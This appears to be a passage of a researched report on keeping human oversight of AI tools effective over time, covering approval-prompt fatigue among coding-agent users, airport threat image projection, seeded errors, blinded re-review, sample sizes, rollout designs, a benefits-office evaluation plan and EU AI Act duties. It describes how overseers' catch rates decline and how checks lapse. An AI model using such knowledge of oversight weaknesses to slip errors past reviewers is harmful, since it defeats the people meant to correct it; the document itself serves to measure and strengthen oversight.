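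Developers do report a longer decline. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of the respondents on permissions said they had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after seeing many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another had become more cautious after reading horror stories about agents. People may misremember their earlier habits, and many would be reluctant to admit to carelessness, so the true share could be higher.

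The two kinds of decline can also add up. Suppose a developer sees 200 prompts in a working day, catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 and 5% after that, and recovers fully overnight. A trial with 50 prompts would measure a catch rate of 17%, but the average over the day would be 8%, even on the first day of routine use.

Developers like this one might turn off the prompts in 20% of sessions when they are new and 40% once they are experienced, as in Anthropic's February study. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, prompts would then stop 6.4% of them at first and 4.8% later. The share stopped would fall by a quarter solely because of the changed settings, with developers answering the remaining prompts exactly as before. Developers might prevent some of the other harm by interrupting the agent.

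It is unclear whether developers' attention recovers between sessions, because no published study seems to have planted dangerous commands in the same developers' approval prompts on different days.

A small laboratory study suggests that attention can rise and fall quickly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the tests provided but contained a hidden defect, and in another two it visibly failed the tests. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

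Participants also improved during the study. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. After seeing which of their solutions had been wrong, they fixed 51.4% in the next three. The feedback may have caused this, but every participant received it, so practice could also explain the improvement. Defects were also far more common than in most real work.

Participants did some extra checking in 91.7% of the tasks with hidden defects in the first round and 91.4% in the second. In the second round, more of their checks tested something that could reveal the defect, and they were better at recognising it when they saw it. Their catch rate nearly doubled, but a log of how often they checked the agent's work would have shown no improvement.

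## How to evaluate oversight as it works in routine use

To find out whether overseers still catch errors two years after a pilot, an organisation has to know which outputs were wrong. It can plant errors or have experts re-check a sample of real decisions. It also needs a comparison that shows why the share of errors caught has changed, since fatigue, a new software version and a busier office require different remedies.

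### Planting errors in airport luggage

A seeded error is a known mistake placed in the ordinary workflow to see whether the overseer catches it. Airports use a similar method to test screeners, the officers who look for weapons and bombs in X-ray images of luggage. A system called threat image projection (TIP) occasionally adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it in connection with radar operators and industrial inspectors.

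TIP usually adds a fake threat to 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a fake. If it was, the screener looks at the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff inspect the bag. The system records each fake as found or missed, so the airport always has an up-to-date catch rate.

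Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fakes shown to 728 screeners at a European airport between July 2015 and June 2019. The share that screeners found rose over the four years to about 90%. If experience, training or better hiring explains the rise, checking improved in routine use. But screeners may also have learned to recognise the fakes. Each of the airport's two image libraries showed only about 250 items, from four angles each. The average screener saw 345 fakes in six months, so they probably saw the typical item more than once a year.

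The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to get prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners caught 79% of these items, a lower rate than for fakes. Those who did better with fakes also did better in the covert tests. TIP therefore seems useful for comparing screeners or time periods, but a screener who scores 90% would not necessarily find 90% of real threats.

### How seeding can mislead

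The fake threats used to test baggage screeners sometimes look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 threat image projection (TIP) images. About a third of the images contained a visual flaw or showed an unlikely situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The flaws seem to make only a modest difference to how often screeners miss the fakes. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), by the same researchers, estimated that screeners would have missed 12.8% of fakes instead of 11.7% if none had been oddly aligned with the other items in the bag. That estimate does not cover unlikely situations or familiar images.

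A more basic problem is that seeding makes errors less rare, and people find more targets when targets are common. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 32 students found 68.0% of the rare letters they were looking for. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a target, the students found 75.6% of the rare letters in the ordinary displays. In another experiment, seeding only one kind of letter did not help people find the other kind. An organisation that seeds only wrong payment amounts might therefore catch more of those errors but learn nothing about wrongly refused claims.

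Seeding can also make people reject more correct outputs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested seeding on volunteers who searched simulated mammograms, and both detections and false alarms rose. However, the seeding raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. An office that raised its share of wrong outputs from 2% to 2.5% would probably change people's behaviour much less.

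An organisation that seeds errors during an evaluation and then stops may be removing part of what produced the good results. It should either keep seeding errors permanently or assume that the catch rate will be somewhat lower without them.

Buser and colleagues also warn that screeners who see threats only through TIP may assume a suspicious bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no fake threat. Partly for this reason, they recommend that airports keep running covert tests.

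### Re-checking real decisions

Blinded re-review measures how overseers handle errors that nobody planted. An expert re-examines a random sample of past cases without knowing the overseer's decision or its date, and reaches their own answer before seeing the machine's. The sample has to include both approved and rejected outputs, because approved outputs alone would show which errors overseers missed, but not which errors they caught or which correct outputs they rejected. Mixing old and new cases keeps a gradual change in the expert's standards from being mistaken for a change in the overseers' performance.

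When errors are rare, even a low rate of mistakes by the expert can badly distort the measured catch rate. In the earlier example, 200 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and the overseer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. Suppose the expert recognises every real error but also mislabels 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs as wrong. That adds 98 false errors, of which the overseer will have rejected only about one. The measured catch rate would be 121 out of 298, or 41%, although the true rate is 60%. A second expert should therefore check every apparent error.

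The EDPS points out that reviewing a sample after the fact comes too late to prevent harm and may miss errors outside the sample. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An organisation that does this needs to weight the results, or the hardest cases will dominate its estimate of the catch rate.

Waiting for failures to come to light is even slower. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses a proposal by Chan and colleagues that AI companies examine known defects and how much human and automated review each had received. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that these are lagging indicators.

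Approval rates and review times are easy to collect, but both can change for many reasons besides how well people check. People may also use part of a recommendation, as Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) note in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, and a log that records only acceptance or rejection would not show this. A sudden change in either figure is a good reason to do the next re-review sooner.

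### How many errors a comparison needs

To compare two periods, an organisation needs enough wrong outputs in each. A common standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If the catch rate is *p*₁ in the first period and *p*₂ in the second, the number of wrong outputs needed in each period is about:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

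Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% requires about 95 errors in each period (7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04). If 2% of outputs are wrong, experts would have to re-check about 4,750 outputs per period to find that many.

| Fall in catch rate | Wrong outputs needed per period | Outputs to re-check if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 30% | 40 | 2,000 |
| 60% to 40% | 95 | 4,750 |
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 19,250 |

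Seeding errors is attractive mainly because an office that plants 95 of them knows where they are and does not have to search thousands of decisions to find them.

The formula treats every error as separate evidence, but some overseers are more careful than others, so results from the same person are partly redundant. Suppose that differences between people account for 5% of the variation in whether someone catches an error. With 19 overseers who each receive five errors, the office would need about 20% more errors than the formula suggests. With five overseers who each receive 19, it would need about 90% more. The increase is smaller if the same people take part in both periods, but it is still better to spread the errors across many people.

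### Designs that separate the causes

In Seoul, doctors' overrides began to rise more steeply only after month 12, so an evaluation should last well beyond a year and report its results month by month.

Evaluators can exclude data from a run-in period, the first weeks of use, when novelty and inexperience both affect the results. They should fix its length in advance so that they can't choose the cut-off that makes the results look best. They should also publish the excluded data separately, because early errors do as much harm as later ones.

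Overseers should have their ordinary staffing and caseload throughout the evaluation. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that evaluations should be as close to real work as possible, partly because a tool's role may change once people use it. For example, advice that helps a clinician in a study may be useless in a hospital if it appears after they have entered the order.

An organisation can find out how much a good result depends on coaching by withdrawing it at randomly chosen sites and continuing it at the others. In Kenya, this could have shown whether clinicians' better responses to alerts would outlast the coaching campaign. The same method works for other kinds of support, such as on-site technical help.

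Having people start using a tool on different dates lets evaluators separate the effect of experience from the effects of season and software version, because people with different amounts of experience then use the same version at the same time. If everyone starts on the same day, all three change together, and evaluators can't tell which of them changed people's behaviour. The starting order should be random, because otherwise the most enthusiastic groups may start first.

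In a stepped-wedge rollout, groups get the tool at different times, usually in random order, until every group has it. Groups that are still waiting show how good decisions are without the tool, and groups that have started show whether its effect changes with experience. A common analysis of these trials assumes that the effect is constant from the first day. That would hide any decline in the effect, so evaluators should estimate it separately for each length of time that groups have used the tool.

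An interrupted time series is useful when a change reaches everyone at once. Evaluators take regular measurements before and after the change, then compare the later results with what the earlier trend predicted, as Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince did in Allegheny County. This can distinguish a sudden jump from a gradual drift, but it cannot separate the effects of two changes made in the same month. It also cannot show how a tool's arrival affected the catch rate, because the tool had no outputs to check before then. It is better suited to later changes, such as a software update or a staff cut.

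### A plan for a benefits office

Suppose a city benefits office has 64 caseworkers in 16 teams of four, and each caseworker decides 200 claims a month. The office adopts an AI tool that recommends whether to pay a claim and how much, and the caseworker makes the final decision. About 2% of the recommendations are wrong, or about 256 of the 12,800 made each month.

The office randomly divides the teams into four groups, which start using the tool in months 1, 4, 7 and 10. Until a team starts, the tool runs in shadow mode, so the office can compare its recommendations with decisions caseworkers made without seeing them. Each team's first month is a run-in period. Caseloads and staffing don't change. Every team receives coaching for six months, after which two randomly chosen teams in each group stop receiving it. The evaluation lasts 24 months, so even the last group uses the tool for more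 than a year.

If the catch rate falls, the timing will help to show why.

| Cause of the fall | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months of experience | Month 7 | Month 10 | Month 13 | Month 16 |
| Loss of coaching | Month 7, in two teams | Month 10, in two teams | Month 13, in two teams | Month 16, in two teams |
| Software update in month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |

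Real data would be less tidy, because the effects of experience may build gradually and those of coaching may take time to wear off. With only eight teams losing the coaching, a small effect could also be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between teams.

Once a team starts using the tool, each of its caseworkers receives one seeded error a month, never the same one twice. When all the teams are using it, this gives 192 seeded errors a quarter, enough to detect a fall of about 15 percentage points between two quarters. Each error is a copy of an old claim with new personal details and a wrong recommendation, modelled on a mistake the tool has made. The office prepares the whole set before launch and draws from it at random, so that the errors do not become easier or harder over time.

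Two experts also independently re-review 400 random decisions a month, and a third settles disagreements. A quarter's sample would contain about 24 natural errors, so the estimated catch rate could be off by 20 percentage points in either direction. A year's sample would contain about 96, enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 40% between the first year and the second. The re-reviews also measure the false rejection rate, to within about 0.6 percentage points each quarter if the rate is 1%.

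Before launch, the office should write down which result will trigger action, so managers cannot lower the standard later. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar commitment for AI companies. Auditors would test whether researchers understand the work AI has done for them, and the work would stop if they did not.

Suppose reviewers catch 60% of seeded errors in the first three months after the run-in. The office could commit to acting if the catch rate falls below 50% in any later quarter. If the true rate stayed at 60%, the chance of a false alarm in a given quarter would be less than 1%. If it fell to 40%, the office would almost certainly notice. The office should publish monthly figures but not act on them alone. With only 64 seeded errors a month, the measured rate would fall below 50% in about 4% of months even if the true rate stayed at 60%, so there would probably be at least one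 false alarm over two years.

The threshold should also depend on how much harm the errors do. At a catch rate of 60%, about 102 wrong recommendations a month get through, and at 50%, about 128 do. The office might decide that even 102 is too many, or set a stricter threshold for wrongful refusals than for small overpayments.

If the catch rate drops below the threshold, a second caseworker starts checking every refusal the tool recommends while the office investigates. If the fall is limited to teams without coaching, the office resumes coaching them. If it coincides with a software update or a heavier caseload, the office reverses that change if it can. If the rate is still below 50% a quarter later, the office switches the recommendations off until it has solved the problem.

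Someone outside the caseworkers' teams should run the evaluation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, in which people use data gathered over longer periods to change the system, the task or the organisation. A team leader who has to meet targets for real-time oversight may not have time for systemic oversight.

### Cost, fairness and changing software

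The re-reviews take the most time of any part of the plan. If each expert spends half an hour on a case, 400 cases a month take 400 hours, or about two and a half full-time jobs. Measuring the natural catch rate every quarter instead of every year would take about four times as long. A smaller office could rely mainly on seeding and re-review perhaps 100 cases a month, but it would know much less about natural errors and false rejections.

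The office can tell staff that it plants errors without saying which claims are fake. Airport screeners also know about TIP. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted images because they thought it would be impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. The announcement may make staff more careful, but this should not distort comparisons over time unless they gradually forget about it.

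Staff would have better reason to object if managers used the results to rank or punish individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than measurement error. They recommend at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the person. At one seeded error a month, a caseworker would need more than eight years to reach 100.

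Telling caseworkers about each seeded error they miss would help them learn, but it could also change how cautious they are. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which feedback after every search made people less willing to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that nothing was there. Feedback on seeded errors alone might have the opposite effect, by making errors seem more common. The office should keep the same feedback policy throughout, whichever it chooses.

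Planted errors must not harm applicants. Planting them in copies of claims is safer than altering recommendations on real claims, because no real person loses money if a caseworker approves a wrong refusal. The software should still block any payment or letter for the copies, and the office should test that block before launch. However, a caseworker who phones the applicant or looks them up in another database may discover that the claim is fake.

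The tool will probably change several times in two years, and freezing it for the evaluation would leave known faults in place. The office can record which version produced each recommendation and give half the teams each update a month early. It should also add new seeded errors based on the latest version's mistakes, but report them separately from the original set.

A better tool also makes seeding more intrusive. If an update cut the tool's own error rate from 2% to 0.5%, one seeded error per 200 claims would double the number of errors that caseworkers see. The office could seed less often, but it would need longer to detect a decline in oversight.

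### What the law requires after deployment

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the design of high-risk systems, and two other articles are relevant to oversight in routine use. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor how the systems operate. Article 72 requires suppliers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, partly to check that the system still complies with the Act.

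None of these articles expressly requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch errors, even once. A regulator could argue that Article 72 implies this requirement, because suppliers must keep checking that their systems comply with rules that include Article 14. But a supplier might respond that its system still lets people override outputs, which is little evidence that they do so when they should. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the Act expects overseers to interpret outputs, watch for anomalies and guard against over-reliance, but that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at every decision.

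Most of these duties do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation postponed the main deadline for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the duties on human oversight. Those uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes mostly gave the EU more time. A benefits office could also use that time to evaluate its oversight. If it began in January 2027, it would have almost a year of results by the deadline.

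The EDPS paper goes further than the Act but is not binding and offers no legal interpretation. It calls for regular external audits of human oversight, including how much people rely on the system's outputs, but does not say how often. It also describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their overseers' performance. The paper recommends TIP-like tests to keep overseers alert, and says that TIP prevents complacency. The airport data cannot show this, because Buser and colleagues had no comparison group without TIP.

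In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Its questions covered how people interact with the devices, but the request created no new duties. The FDA does not appear to require manufacturers to measure repeatedly how often clinicians catch a device's mistakes.

Airport security rules come closest to such a requirement. Many countries mandate TIP, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues, and EU rules lead many airports to retrain screeners whose catch rate falls below a minimum. These screeners must pass a test before they return to work. The rules show that regulators can require organisations to keep measuring how well people detect rare problems, although they apply to luggage screening, not AI oversight.
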